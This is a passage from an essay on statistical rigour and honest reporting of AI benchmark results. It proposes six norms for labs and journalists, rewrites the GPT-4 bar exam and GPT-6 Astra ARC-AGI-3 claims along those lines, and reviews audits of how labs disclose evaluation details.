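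A calculation before the test would have predicted this problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *v* / *d*²

questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two systems' results on a question. For a gap of 2.6 points and a correlation of 0.5, *v* is about 0.19 and *n* is more than 2,200. OSWorld has 361 usable tasks, so it was never likely to separate two scores that close.

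Public bodies have since taken up much of this advice. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to benchmark testing, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary. The guide's sections on reporting cover statistical uncertainty and how to qualify claims. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

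Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula for confidence intervals works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but is unreliable below a few hundred. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval of 76% to 90%. The Canadian post gives 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval, a method that works better for small samples. The choice of method matters more for scores near 100%. For Claude's perfect score on the Korean entrance exam, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from about 95% to 100%.

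### The 2025 review of benchmarks

Most academic papers that introduce benchmarks don't report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. These were selected from 46,114 papers at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, using a keyword search, a language model and 29 expert reviewers.

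Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused questions from human exams or other existing sources, which can make scores misleading. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one doesn't predict how it would handle harder numbers.

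The paper makes eight recommendations, including that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, choose representative questions and check that nothing else, such as a complicated answer format, lowers the score. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives an example of an unsupported claim, in which a model does well on medical exam questions and is then credited with a doctor's expertise.

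The press release also overstated one finding by reporting that around half of the benchmarks measured abstract ideas such as reasoning without clearly defining them. In the paper, 78.2% of the articles gave a definition, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That criticism is milder and depends more on judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Whether a paper contains an error bar is easier to settle, so the 16% figure is probably more reliable. It covers papers from 2024 and earlier, before most readers could have acted on Miller's advice.

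### Six norms

These proposals and the cases in earlier sections suggest six norms for anyone who publishes a capability claim. Each would have prevented or reduced a particular misunderstanding.

| Norm | The case it addresses |
|---|---|
| Fix the threshold before the test and give the reason | Two chief executives or presidents announced AGI without stating any threshold |
| Name the reference group | GPT-4's "top 10%" came from a February sitting with many repeat candidates |
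| Publish the full curve, or results at several thresholds | A headline about "a week's worth of human work" left out the success rate |
| Report standard and developer harness results side by side, labelled | OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with its rivals' scores from another harness |
| Report results for one try and for repeated tries | A consistency score of 92.4% became a claim that a model "fails nearly 8% of the time" |
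| Correct published figures visibly | The students' score on OSWorld stayed in use after more than 300 fixes to the test |

Fixing a threshold in advance only helps if the rules also cover unclear results. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) have experts write down each requirement before testing and break it into statements that a single answer either meets or doesn't. For example, a chatbot for a measles outbreak must ask about vaccination status when it doesn't know it. Graders can also mark a statement "cannot be determined". Whether Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test at the Royal Society in 2014 depended on whether an "unsure" verdict counted as fooling a judge, which a published rule would have settled beforehand.

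Evaluators sometimes discover during testing that they chose a bad threshold, as ARC Prize did when it changed its threshold from the second-best human player to a median. They should be free to change it if they publish the old rule, the new one and the effect on the scores. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators record what they changed in a protocol, why, and how it affected the results.

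The same guidance supports publishing two harness results. It recommends scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to measure a model's best performance.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for running each task more than once. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They run each task five times and want reports to show how results vary on each task, so that users can tell consistent failures from random ones.

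Correcting a benchmark can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a grader that accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong. In the same research, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after researchers repaired a benchmark. Anyone who quoted the old ranking would need to know it had changed. The researchers want benchmark makers to keep maintaining their tests but report that many are reluctant to commit to this.

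### Norms for journalists

Reporters usually can't rerun a test, but they can check who ran it and on which system. Their stories should name the model and the date of the result, because "AI scores below 25%" was already out of date when The College Fix published it. They should also say whether the developer ran the test. Canada's post asks evaluators to disclose such conflicts of interest, and readers need that information as much as officials do.

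Reporters should say "passed" or "failed" only when someone else has set a pass mark. Humanity's Last Exam has none, so "is failing" was inaccurate whatever the score. An accurate report would have given the score itself, as in "scored 40%". Before comparing two numbers, a reporter should check the footnotes for differences in harness, test version or counting method. Any difference that would change the verdict belongs in the headline or first paragraph. Other details, such as the exact confidence interval when the gap is huge, can go further down or stay in the source.

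News sites should also correct stories where readers will see it, as TNW did with its coverage of the Astra launch.

### Two claims rewritten

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Under the norms, the claim could read:

In a simulation of the Uniform Bar Exam, GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. That score is near the 68th percentile of people who took the Illinois bar exam in July 2018, but just below the 90th percentile of those who took it in February 2019, when more of the candidates were repeating the exam.

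Illinois had published both charts years earlier, so OpenAI could have written this in March 2023. The states had set the pass marks before the test, so OpenAI didn't have to do anything to meet the first norm. A longer version would add that GPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice half than the written one, and that its multiple-choice score depended on the wording of the prompt.

A reported score could also include a margin of error. On 200 multiple-choice questions, a score of 75.7% has a standard error of three percentage points. Based on how much the scaled score changed across Martínez's prompts, the 95% margin is about ten exam points either way. The low end of that range, 288, still passes everywhere. Nobody can calculate a similar margin for the written half, because only two people graded it and they worked together. A writer with room for only a few words can use "GPT-4 passes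 the bar exam", which is consistent with all of these checks.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside two much lower scores from the standard harness. A version that follows the norms would be:

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark's standard harness, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A player who matched the median successful tester's number of moves on every level would score 100%. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's settings for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations, but this table has no results for the other two models with equivalent settings.

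Astra still leads by more than 30 points, so OpenAI would have lost little by writing it this way. ARC Prize went further and published a table of results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table meets the norm of reporting the full curve, and it shows that 99.9% was the best of six results. "GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on puzzle games, or 99.9% with OpenAI's memory settings" is short enough for a headline.

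### Whether labs comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had prompted the model, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion.

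Some of the omissions affected what readers could conclude. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human results, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI's report used a test format that hid an improvement in a dangerous skill, solving laboratory problems in virology. In that format, the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. In the harder format that the test's makers later recommended, the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

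All three researchers helped write STREAM, which didn't exist when the labs published their reports. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but other graders might have scored some criteria differently. The three reports are also from early 2025, so they can't show how labs report now.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a much broader audit, suggests that published results still omit basic details. It covers about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the required settings on average and the developers gave none.

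The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so nobody could check them against another source. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 94 had scores that differed by more than 5%. That 5% cutoff is itself a round number and ignores chance variation, so some of these disagreements may mean little. The database also collects many results from leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may appear in documents it didn't include. Even so, a reader who consults a leaderboard usually can't tell how testers ran the model.

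*HumanVQA* audited human baselines and found that nearly all were reported with a score, but almost none with the conditions people worked under.

ARC Prize set a better example by publishing Astra's results with both harnesses and the cost of each result, although its summary list shows only the higher result.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is cost. At the prices ARC Prize paid, five runs of Astra in the standard harness at one effort level would cost $130,000 to $250,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. Human baselines are expensive too, especially when the participants are specialists.

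Some norms take little work to meet, however. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences, since evaluators already know how many questions they asked and whom they recruited. Repeated runs bring diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen. A developer could therefore repeat only the run behind its main claim a few times and label the rest as single runs. Under the Canadian post's proposal, the amount of disclosure would also depend on the system's risk and impact.

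Reuel and colleagues note that filling in forms duplicates work and that past schemes have had little uptake. Their software collects details that evaluators have already published and marks what is missing. This reduces the work, but it can't recover details that nobody wrote down.

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. Published questions about making a pathogen could help an attacker, and public test questions can end up in the training data of later models. STREAM lets a lab redact the dangerous parts of an example question, or show the details to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. Canada's post suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. Readers still have to trust whoever saw the full version, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. But the number of experts in a baseline, their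 qualifications and the width of a confidence interval rarely help anyone build a weapon, so the need to keep questions secret doesn't justify leaving those out.

Many readers also need one number or one sentence. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, policy staff said they had too little time to piece together technical details and wanted clear conclusions. The researchers' site therefore opens with a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If the settings are missing, readers learn there that nobody has documented how testers prompted the model. A single headline number can also help these readers if the writer chooses it to fit the claim. That means using the result from the standard harness to compare companies and the result from the developer's harness to describe what customers will get. The other result can follow in the next sentence.

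The last objection is that labs will learn to satisfy the checklist without informing anyone. Canada's post warns that rigid rules can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague checklist items, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with specific ones about who wrote the test questions and whether anyone checked the answers. A lab that answers these items honestly reveals its weak points, even if it only wanted credit for completing the checklist.

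Disclosure can still fail when a lab puts it in the wrong place, as OpenAI did with its footnote about Astra's harness. Under the norm, labs should therefore report both results side by side. STREAM's points measure only how much a lab disclosed, but a lab could advertise its total as proof of safety. Reuel and colleagues avoid this problem by listing what is missing without giving grades, rankings or pass marks.
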